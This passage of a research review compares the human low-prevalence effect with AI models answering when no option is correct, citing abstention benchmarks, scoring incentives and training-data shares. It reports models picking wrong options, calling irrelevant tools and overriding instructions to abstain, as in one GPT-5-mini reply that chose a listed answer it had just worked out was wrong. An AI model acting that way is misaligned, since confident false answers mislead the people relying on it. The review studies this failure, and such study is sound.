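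This seems to contradict the low-prevalence effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, obtained both results from the same people by testing them with and without feedback. Each volunteer judged 600 dots in each condition. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, and the share then dropped to 10% for the remaining 400, without any announcement. After the drop, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue, whatever the shade, when they had feedback, and more dots blue when they didn't. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either condition, but their criterion moved in opposite directions.

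Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people know only their own answers. If they notice that they keep answering "not blue", they may suspect that they have become too strict and start answering "blue" more readily. With feedback, they also learn about their errors, and rarity changes which errors are most common. An observer who misjudges 16% of blue dots and 16% of the others makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms at 50% prevalence. At 10% prevalence, the same observer makes 16 misses and 144 false alarms per 1,000 dots, so nine out of ten corrections are for wrongly answering "blue", and the natural response is to give that answer less often.

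The dots are a special case, however, because purple and blue have no agreed boundary, so without feedback people could put it wherever they liked. In tasks with a more definite right answer, removing feedback has mostly eliminated the criterion shift rather than reversing it.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. With feedback, people missed 39.7% of hazards when 4% of clips contained one and 18.2% when half did. A separate group without feedback missed 26.6% when hazards were rare and 23.6% when they were common, which is not a reliable difference. A third group, which received feedback only after missing a hazard, missed 25.6% and 16.1%, a difference between those of the other two groups.

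Feedback increased missed hazards by about half but more than halved total errors. At 4% prevalence, people with feedback would miss about 16 hazards and raise about 13 false alarms in 1,000 clips. For those without it, the group's average criterion and sensitivity imply about 11 missed hazards and 56 false alarms.

Medical images give similar results. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed the decisions of 803 people who used a phone app to judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. With feedback, people were more reluctant to report a melanoma when 20% of the images showed one than when half did. Without feedback, c was 0.34 at the higher prevalence and 0.31 at the lower, a slight shift in the direction of concept change that could easily be due to chance. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification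 of blast cells*, tested novices and medical professionals on images of white blood cells, some of which were blasts (abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia). With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blasts when blasts were rare, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group shifted much, if at all.

In Weatherford and colleagues' second face experiment, the criterion shifted when students got feedback on every trial or only on errors, but there was no detectable shift without feedback. In their third, which used the most varied photographs, a smaller shift remained without feedback. Both results without feedback are tentative, because each experiment divided about 85 students among nine conditions, with only about nine in each.

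Cox (2026) made the same comparison for visual search in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, presented at a conference in May 2026. In each of two experiments, about 100 people looked for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. With feedback, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, the miss rate did not reliably change when targets were rare, but false alarms increased. Cox takes this increase as a sign of concept change. But a shift in criterion alone should also have reduced misses, and more false alarms with no reliable change in misses could also mean that people had become less accurate.

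Feedback probably matters because it reveals how rare the targets are, so people who already know this can become more reluctant to report targets without it. In the blood-cell paper, Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which both novices and experts became reluctant to report rare targets after being told the prevalence at the start of each block. Radiologists reading mammograms in a clinic know that cancer is rare, which would explain why they miss more cancers there even though nobody corrects them case by case. But a vague warning may not be enough. Kosovicheva and colleagues told all their volunteers when hazards would be "relatively rare", and the 16 people without feedback still showed no reliable shift in how readily they reported hazards.

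### A criterion that outlasts its feedback

What people do after feedback ends is more important for a system that learns in one setting and works in another. In a second experiment by Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 48 people sorted shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Those who began without feedback widened the rare category, as with the dots. Those who began with feedback kept the strict criterion they had learned while the category was rare, even after the feedback ended.

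Wolfe's skin-lesion data show the same carry-over on a much larger scale, in 2,080 pairs of consecutive 80-image blocks. After a block with feedback and few melanomas, people were less willing to report a melanoma in the next block, even if that block had more melanomas or no feedback. They were more willing after a block with feedback and many melanomas. Blocks without feedback had little or no influence on what followed. The carry-over was modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, but it was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first. It also did not fade detectably with time, though some people started the next block a day or more later.

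The clearest case comes from 12 of the novices in the blood-cell study. They first judged cells with feedback while the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%. The feedback then stopped, and for the next 120 images half of the cells were blasts again. The novices remained strongly reluctant to report a blast, with a criterion of 0.83 over the first 60 of these images and 0.91 over the last 60. Without feedback, they apparently had no way of knowing that blasts had become more common.

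If language models learn as these people did, they should behave like the novices. Suppose no-answer cases are rare in training, and a model starts out equally prone to declining when there is an answer and answering when there is none. It will be corrected far more often for the first error, and so should become less likely to decline. Nobody corrects it in use, so this tendency should persist even with users whose questions often have no answer. The model also shouldn't gradually decline more often, as people did with the dots, because a model that gets each question in a separate conversation has no record of its earlier replies.

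This prediction would be less plausible if models trained on a larger share of no-answer cases were no more likely to decline, or if a model's tendency to decline shifted with the mix of questions it meets in use, without anyone correcting it or telling it how many have no answer. The prediction also assumes that training rewards a model for declining when nothing fits. If training instead treats every declined question as a failure, the scoring will teach the model not to decline, however common no-answer cases are.

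## How often do AI systems choose an answer when none is right?

If training has made models too reluctant to decline, they should give many false answers. They do, but how many depends heavily on the test. In studies from 2026, models gave false answers in almost none of the no-answer cases on some tests and in almost all of them on others.

Researchers get most of this evidence by deleting the right option from a multiple-choice question and giving a model the wrong ones. They may add "none of the above" as an option, say in the instructions that the model can decline, or do neither. The method takes little effort, and researchers know exactly which questions have no right answer, as long as none of the remaining options is defensible.

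### Questions the model can already solve

A model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the right one. Kim and Jung largely ruled this out by counting only questions that a model could reliably solve. They used 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, and deleted the correct option from each question. They told the model that it would earn four points for a correct answer, lose one point for a wrong answer, and score zero for abstaining. No remaining option could earn the four points, but omitting the reward would have revealed that the correct answer was missing.

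The table shows how often models gave false answers under three versions of the prompt. One stated only the scoring rule, and the other two added an instruction about when to abstain. Kim and Jung tested three of the models only with the last version.

| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
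| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 19.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 10.2% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | – | 8.6% |

Telling models that the list might contain no right answer cut false answers by about a third or more in every model tested both ways. Telling them to abstain if unsure helped much less, and not at all in three models. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, has the lowest rate of false answers, but almost a quarter of its replies in no-answer cases were incomplete or unreadable, and Kim and Jung left those replies out.

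Changing the penalty for a wrong answer from half a point to two points moved no model's rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. This may be less surprising than it looks. If p is the chance that an option will be marked correct and L is the penalty, answering beats abstaining when

4p > L(1 − p), or p > L / (4 + L)

That puts the break-even chance at 11% for the smallest penalty, 20% for the middle one and 33% for the largest. A model whose confidence is below 11% should abstain under all three penalties and one whose confidence is above 33% should answer under all three, so changing the penalty should affect replies only when confidence is between those values.

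In two of its replies, GPT-5-mini solved the problem and still chose a wrong option. In one, it had to sum an infinite series, correctly got about 1.582, and chose 1.618 because that was the closest number listed. In the other, it had to find how many points a network needs to guarantee that it contains either three points all joined to one another or two points that are not joined. It worked out that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was missing from the options. It then recalled a better-known version of the problem whose answer is 6, and concluded that 6 must be the intended answer.

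That second reply breaks the instruction to abstain, but it is not foolish. Question writers make mistakes, and Kim and Jung set aside 47 of the original 1,237 questions because the marked answer looked wrong. Under their scoring, a one-in-five chance that the writer meant 6 is enough to justify choosing it. The model used the list as evidence of what the writer meant, which makes sense if lists nearly always contain the right answer. However, two hand-picked replies can't show how common this reasoning is.

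In all these tests, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. When they had to answer immediately, false answers rose from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, although both solved far fewer of the intact questions too. GPT-5-mini, which can reason privately before it replies, hardly changed.

### Earlier models, and students

Góral and colleagues found in *Wait, that's not an option* that many models choose an option even when every option is wrong. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite this earlier study as evidence that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, suppresses the ability to notice that a list has no right answer.

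Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, measured how the accuracy of 28 models changed when "None of the above" replaced the right option. They used questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and left out those for which the change would make no sense. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. Tam and colleagues describe a consistent drop of 30 to 50%. In percentage points, the drop was within that range for 20 of the 28 models and ranged from 16 to 60 across all of them.

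Students also find these questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which the average exam score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. This 19-point drop is about half the models' average, but the comparison is loose because the students answered different questions.

One proposed explanation is that models choose the least bad option, whether or not it is correct. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found that most models, with the exception of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, failed to choose "none of the above" even after seeing worked examples in which it was right. A model that chooses this way will still do well on ordinary tests, where the least bad option is the right one.

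### From mathematics to medicine

In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and then look for it on the list. In other subjects, it may have to compare the options with one another, and one always comes out best. Tam and colleagues found the smallest losses in mathematics and some of the largest in business ethics. They report losses of 14.6% and 48.1% in their summary, and 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics in their analysis by subject.

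Kim and Jung found a similar contrast when they tested 340 questions from a mixture of subjects. GPT-5-mini gave false answers to 42.2% of the questions it could reliably solve, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 32.7% and 8.6%. Subject may not be the whole reason, because deleting the right option left three wrong options on the mixed questions and nine on the mathematics questions.

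Some of the highest rates come from medical questions. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) took 500 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams and 490 from African medical schools, and deleted the right option from half of each set. They mixed the altered and unaltered questions together and told five models to select the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. A second prompt added that a model must abstain unless it was highly confident that an option was clearly correct. The table gives the false-answer rates.

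| Model | American questions | With the stricter prompt | African questions | With the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |

The stricter prompt reduced accuracy on intact questions only slightly, by about one percentage point on average. The exception was Grok 3, which improved the most on no-answer cases but lost more accuracy on intact questions.

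These rates include questions the models could not have answered anyway, so they are not directly comparable with those in mathematics. Some of the false answers may also be defensible. Medical questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and once the best option is removed, the second best may be a reasonable reply to a request for "the best answer". Kim and Jung discarded 60 of 400 mixed-subject questions because the marked answer was doubtful or a second option was defensible. Handler and colleagues do not describe checking their questions for these problems.

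A test called MedQAbstain avoids some of this ambiguity. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, deleted the right answers from medical questions, added the option "I abstain", and presented the choice as affecting patients. Leading models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. A model has no medical grounds for preferring any option without a question, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain its choice. It is more likely that the models treated answering as the default.

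False answers also occur without a list of options. Handler and colleagues gave the same five models health queries that doctors had judged too vague to answer safely. When the query contained no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more detail in 73 to 96% of cases. When it hinted at an emergency, they failed to urge the patient to seek care in only 5 to 36%. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, judged the replies, though a second model mostly agreed with it. Models evidently can hold back when something prompts them to, but missing information alone often doesn't.

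### How the way out is offered

The largest differences come from how a test lets a model decline. Wang and colleagues compared three ways, using multiple-choice questions about videos. On one set of questions, the false-answer rates of 11 models ranged from 59 to 92% when "None of the above" was a listed option. When the instructions only permitted that reply, the rates ranged from 56 to 99%, excluding one model whose output had broken down into repetition. When the prompt did not mention that reply, they ranged from 98 to 100%.

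The last result gives little evidence about the models' judgement, because they were following a prompt that told them to reply with the letter of an option. The first result gives more. When the six models whose probabilities Wang and colleagues examined chose a wrong option, they were not usually close to choosing "none". They usually gave the printed "none" option a probability close to zero, and they gave the wrong option about as much probability as they had given their chosen answers in the intact questions.

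A model's odds of choosing "none" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher on questions it had answered correctly when the right answer was listed. Yet giving the models more frames from each video made them better at answering those original questions and worse at detecting a missing answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra detail makes it easier to match some option to the video, without making the model more likely to reject them all.

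The wording of the printed option also matters. Tam and colleagues tried four phrases on three models. The small Llama model chose "None of the above" in 32% of the cases where it was right, but "Answer not found" in only 13%. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain helped far more with medical questions than altering the questions, using a larger model or prompting more elaborately.

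*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test called answer pooling. In one version, a model reads a passage and gets five questions about it, with all 20 options in a single list. It must match each question to an option and can use each option only once. The researchers delete the right answers to two questions and tell the model to write "none" for any question whose answer is missing. The table gives false-answer rates for five of the 11 models that read text. QuALITY and RACE test reading, C-Eval consists of Chinese exam questions, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

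| Model | QuALITY | RACE | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 21% | 24% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 22% | 38% | 57% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 53% | 81% | 84% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 52% | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 97% | 96% | 97% | 99% |

On medical questions with images, nine other models gave false answers in 96 to 100% of cases. The models had to answer immediately, with little or no reasoning, so some would probably do better in ordinary use.

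Eltahir and colleagues also gave the models the QuALITY questions one at a time, with the same answers deleted. Qwen3-8B gave false answers to 99.8% of them in the pooled version, 97.5% when an instruction allowed it to write "none", and 45.7% when "none" was a printed option. The false-answer rates ranked in the same order for every model. But printing the option also increased over-declining in ten of the 11 models, including from zero to 19% in Qwen3-8B.

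### Close and distant wrong options

A missing answer is easier to notice when the remaining options are absurd. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. Munot tested Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, three "decision models" that assign a probability to each item on a list instead of writing text. One task asked which passages supported the answer to a question. Munot removed every supporting passage and added "none of the above".

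All three models chose "none" almost every time when the remaining passages came from unrelated questions. But they gave a false answer 12 to 21% of the time when the remaining passages were the question's own wrong ones, which tend to mention the same people or events.

The models did much worse on a legal task, in which they had to say which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated in a case. The right answer was "none" in 153 cases, and the models chose it only 7 to 37% of the time. Cases reach the court because someone alleges a violation, so the facts nearly always resemble one. But the task also requires legal judgement, and Munot had no version with unrelated options for comparison, so this resemblance may account for only part of the difficulty.

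Wang and colleagues' results with videos are consistent with this. Most of the freely available models detected missing answers less often on questions about the order and timing of events than on other questions. The wrong options on those questions were also closer in meaning to the deleted answer, according to two programs that measure text similarity.

AI systems might also choose a wrong option because it is familiar. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, measured the fame of people, places and things by their Wikipedia page views. In one test, the right answer was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one famous name and two obscure ones. Overall, 22 freely available models chose the famous name 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time.

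Models chose "none" less than half as often as they would have by picking at random, which is more striking than the effect of fame. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the pull of popular names overwhelms uncertainty, but the two obscure names must have shared the remaining 55%, or about 27% each, which is not far below the famous name's share.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite was an exception. It chose "none" 69% of the time on one set of questions, although it got only 31% of the ordinary versions right. With accuracy that low, it seems unlikely that it chose "none" so often by detecting that the right answer was missing. It may have favoured "none" regardless of the question, and the test could not detect this because "none" was right whenever it appeared.

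Models also sometimes choose a software tool when none fits the request. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models requests for which every available tool was irrelevant. Leading models still called a tool 19.8% of the time on average, and freely available ones 37.5%. These error rates are lower than many of those for exam questions, perhaps because a model can reply in ordinary text instead of using a tool, and because the irrelevant tools were far from fitting the request. Tools that almost fit would probably cause more errors.

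### Which models do better

Newer models often do better than their predecessors, but not always. In Kim and Jung's mathematics test, the GPT-5 models gave fewer false answers than the GPT-4.1 models, and in the pooled test Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than Gemini 3.6 Flash on every set of questions. But Claude Opus 4.7, one of the newer models in the medical study, had that study's highest rates of choosing an answer when none was right. Stronger models have since appeared, so these figures may not describe the best systems now in use.

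A model's general ability is a poor guide to how often it chooses an answer when none is right. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both 75% accurate on the QuALITY questions that still had a right answer. When there was no right answer, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave false answers 28% of the time and Flash-Lite 70%. Size is also a poor guide among the freely available models in that test. Seven of the eight gave false answers in at least 87% of the QuALITY no-answer cases, and those seven ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

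### The same rate from different faults

A false-answer rate, like a screener's miss rate, depends on both sensitivity (how well a model tells no-answer cases from the rest) and criterion (how reluctant it is to decline). In the pooled MMLU-Pro test, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, both gave false answers in 61.7% of the no-answer cases. But when a right answer was available, the larger model declined 4.7% of the time and the smaller one 12.0%. These rates give the larger model a sensitivity (d') of 1.4 and a criterion (c) of 0.99, and the smaller one a d' of 0.9 and a c of 0.74. The larger model is more sensitive but also more reluctant to decline, and the two differences cancel out in the false-answer rate.

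A lower false-answer rate can mislead in the same way. On QuALITY, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave false answers 28% of the time in the pooled test and 12% when it got the questions one at a time with "none" printed as an option. Its over-declining rose from 14% to 27%. Sensitivity barely changed, from 1.7 to 1.8, while c fell from 0.24 to −0.28. The model had mostly become more likely to say that nothing fitted, rather than better at recognising when that was true. Most of the other studies don't report an over-declining rate, so this calculation isn't possible for them.

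Even both rates together don't explain why a model is reluctant to say that nothing fits. The reluctance could come from the rarity of no-answer cases in training, from scoring that gives no credit for declining, or from a prompt that asks for the best option. In one check, Eltahir and colleagues varied the share of deleted answers from 20% to 80%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's false-answer rate changed by only 8 percentage points. This suggests that the criterion is not simply a response to the questions at hand. The model may have learned it in training and kept using it, but the wording of the prompt, which stayed the same, could also have set it.

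## How rare are no-answer cases in training and test data, and how are they scored?

Rarity can explain why models answer too readily only if no-answer cases are rare in their training data. These cases are usually rare in published datasets, partly because the people who build the datasets remove them. But scoring that gives no credit for declining could also make models answer too readily, even if no-answer cases were common.

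### Question sets

Writers of multiple-choice tests normally put one right option in each list, so the intended share of no-answer cases is close to zero. Góral and Wiśnios (2024), in *When All Options Are Wrong*, start from the premise that most test writers never include such a question on purpose. Some probably get in by accident. About 4% of the answers marked correct in Kim and Jung's mathematics test looked wrong, and some of those lists may have held no right option. In such cases a system still gets the point for picking the marked option, so the scoring rewards choosing an answer when none is right.

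The best records of how often questions have no answer come from reading tests. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of paragraphs and questions about them. In an early version, all 87,599 training questions had an answer in the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a system could do well by picking the words that seemed most related to the question, without checking that they answered it. So they paid online workers to write over 50,000 questions that the paragraph did not answer, though it contained a plausible wrong answer to each. In the new version, SQuAD 2.0, a third of the training questions and about half of the test questions have no answer.

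The best system's F1 score, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, fell from 85.8 on the old test to 66.3 on the new one. On the new test, people scored 89.5, and a system that declined every question would have scored 48.9.

The systems estimated the probability that a question had no answer, and declined to answer when it passed a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues got slightly better results by tuning that threshold on a separate set of questions, half of them unanswerable, than by letting each system give its most probable reply. They suggest this may be because the share of unanswerable questions differed between training and testing. The formula for the best criterion is consistent with that explanation, since for an observer with d' = 2 it gives c = 0.35 when a third of cases have no answer, and 0 when half do.

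*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) attributes most of the unanswerable questions in earlier datasets to noise. Some arose naturally, though, and the builders removed them. For the NewsQA dataset, workers wrote questions after reading only a summary of a news article, and 9.5% of the questions had no answer in the full text, although Rajpurkar and colleagues found some of these mislabelled. People who ask questions about a document often haven't read it either, so 9.5% may be a better guide to how often ordinary questions have no answer than the final dataset's zero.

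Questions that a model should decline are more common in tests designed to measure whether models decline to answer. They make up 20% to more than half of the questions in the tests of this kind that *Know Your Limits* lists.

### Tool lists and mathematics

Some developers of tool-calling models added no-answer cases because a popular test contained them. In *APIGen*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) released about 60,000 requests, each with a list of tools and the correct call. Their checks discarded any entry whose call did not serve the request, which ruled out requests that no tool fitted. To train their own models, they then made 8,000 no-answer cases by deleting a tool or a piece of information that the call needed. They say they did this because the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used ranking, tests for such cases.

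Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, added 7,500 no-answer cases to the same 60,000 after noticing that as training on the original set made a model better at calling tools, it also made it worse at detecting when none fitted.

In the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, 1,124 of the 5,106 cases fall into the two categories where no tool is relevant, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, the documentation for a program that runs the test. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe the leaderboard in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

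| Data | Cases | Share with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, training | 87,599 | 0% |
| SQuAD 2.0, training | 130,319 | 33% |
| SQuAD 2.0, test | 8,862 | 49% |
| APIGen, as released | about 60,000 | 0% |
| APIGen with Hammer's additions | about 67,500 | 11% |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | 5,106 | 22% |

A model could do badly on cases where no tool fitted and still get a respectable overall score. In the June 2024 rankings that Liu and colleagues reproduce, GPT-3.5-Turbo called no tool in only 2% of these cases, yet scored 64% overall. One configuration of Mistral Small called no tool in more than 99% of them but scored 24% overall, because it so often failed to make the right call when a tool did fit.

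Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems rewards a model for right answers, so each problem needs a reference answer to check against. Developers may also filter the problems by difficulty. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) filtered a set of about 17,000 problems assembled for reinforcement learning, keeping those that a strong model solved at least once in eight tries and a weak model never solved. A problem with no solution could pass this filter only if its reference answer was that no solution exists.

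When the same filter was applied to SQuAD 2.0, 26.5% of the questions in the resulting training set had no answer with one pair of models, and 49.9% with another. This is probably because the second pair's weak model rarely declined to answer, so more of the unanswerable questions counted as ones it had failed. In a separate test, it declined on only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 30.6% for the first pair's weak model. Selecting questions by difficulty can therefore greatly change the share of unanswerable questions without anyone intending it.

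OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the mix of examples they use to train their leading models, so the share of no-answer cases could be far higher than in public datasets, or lower.

An experiment by Góral and Wiśnios suggests that the later stages of training matter. They gave simple additions with two wrong options to Qwen-Math-7B and to a version of it further trained to follow instructions. Qwen-Math-7B rejected both options or wrote the correct sum 96.5% of the time, while the further-trained version did so 8% of the time. A shortage of no-answer examples could have caused the drop, but so could the scoring, or the model may simply have learned to choose from whatever list the user supplies.

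### Why guessing never loses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in exams. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than declining whenever p is above 0. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random will gain a point about once in 365 tries and lose nothing on the others.

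Their proof assumes that every question has some answer that earns the point. In a no-answer case where declining earns nothing, every reply scores 0, so guessing still scores no worse than declining. Declining can become the better choice only if it earns credit or wrong answers lose marks.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. The model is told to give 3 or 4 to replies that do not help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as factual errors, so "I don't know" might score less than a partly invented answer.

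Ten tests are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. Some tests do credit declining, such as the Bias Benchmark for QA. In one of its questions, a model must choose who probably planted a bomb after a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene, and the right option is that nobody can tell. But that test appears on a safety leaderboard, and a developer who wants to advertise a model's ability will cite other tests.

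*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds a comparison of two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but by answering more often it gave only 4.6 more right answers per 100 questions, along with 56 more wrong ones. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

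OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though declining to answer lowered its accuracy, so leaderboards do not determine how a company trains its models. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers consider leaderboard scores when choosing data, designs and algorithms, but they did not measure the effect by training models under different scoring rules.

Public disclosures suggest that AI companies know about the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which in December 2025 ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They also cite a "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong one. Neither disclosure includes the rewards used in training.

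Scoring is only half of Kalai and colleagues' account of invented facts. A language model first learns to predict text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to give false answers to at least about a fifth of questions about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding plenty of "I don't know" to the text would not prevent most of these errors, so a scarcity of "I don't know" examples can't fully explain invented facts. Their result applies less to a model that correctly works out 1:4 and then picks 1:3 from the list, since that model does not lack the fact.

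### How sure is sure enough?

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct marks for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. They pick a threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining. Answering then beats declining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t.

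With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. With t = 0, there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so the model should always guess.

The same rule covers no-answer cases. If a model thinks there is a 40% chance that nothing on the list is right, its confidence in the best option can't exceed 60%, so it should decline when the threshold t is 0.75. The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate and the model acts on the stated penalty. Penalties barely changed the models' behavior in Kim and Jung's test, but in the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, raising t nearly always made four other models decline more often.

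### When share and score combine

Suppose that a test does give a point for declining in a no-answer case, and that 1% of its questions are of this kind. A model that always answers loses at most one point in a hundred. It could try to win that point back, but every question it wrongly declines may cost it a point too. If s is the share of no-answer cases, H the hit rate for declining and FA the rate of over-declining, the gain over always answering is

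sH − (1 − s)FA

The table applies this to a model with d' = 2 that uses the best criterion for each share and would otherwise get every answerable question right.

| Share with no answer | Points lost per 100 by always answering | Most that declining can win back | No-answer cases declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 46% |
| 22% | 22 | 10 | 64% |
| 50% | 50 | 34 | 84% |

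When no-answer cases make up 1% of a test, learning when to decline adds a twentieth of a point to the score, which a developer would struggle to detect. At 22%, the share in the Berkeley leaderboard, it adds ten points. This may be why Liu and colleagues made 8,000 extra examples.

Correcting only the share of no-answer questions or only the scoring may not be enough. If declining scores zero and wrong answers lose no points, the third column is zero in every row, even when half of the questions have no answer. If 1% of questions have no answer and a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same model scores best by declining in only 23% of no-answer cases. That is better than 10%, but the model still gives false answers in most of these cases.

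Whether rarity or scoring matters more probably depends on the kind of training. When a model learns by imitating sample replies, there is no scoring, so the share of samples that decline should matter directly. In reinforcement learning, whether the model learns anything from no-answer cases depends on the reward. Adding no-answer cases to the sample replies should therefore make a model decline more often if their rarity is the problem, but adding them to reinforcement learning without rewarding the right reply should have little effect.

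## Does raising the share of no-answer cases in training make models decline more?

A good way to test this is to train several copies of one model in the same way and vary only the share of no-answer cases. Comparing finished models is less reliable because they also differ in size, data and scoring. In most of the few experiments of this kind, a larger share made models decline more, but how training rewards declining and which no-answer cases it includes can matter as much.

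### What reasoning training does to declining

Developers train models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This seems to make models less likely to decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises or missing details. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

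Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar drop when they trained four small models on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

Neither result shows that rarity is the cause. When every training problem has an answer, training lacks no-answer cases and also never rewards "I don't know". Either or both could have caused the drop.

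### Adding unanswerable problems

To see whether unanswerable problems would prevent the drop, Shi and colleagues repeated the training with 0, 1, 10, 30 or 50% of about 40,000 problems replaced by unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by editing solvable problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact, making it vague or adding an impossible condition. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that 87% of the edits had worked.

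In one problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 upwards on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The numbers must have run from 1 to 69, and the missing one is 7. The edited version doesn't mention that the numbers start at 1, so 7 is no longer the only possible answer. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers, worked out that they ran from 27 to 44, and answered 37, which also fits. After training that included unanswerable problems, the same model replied that it didn't know.

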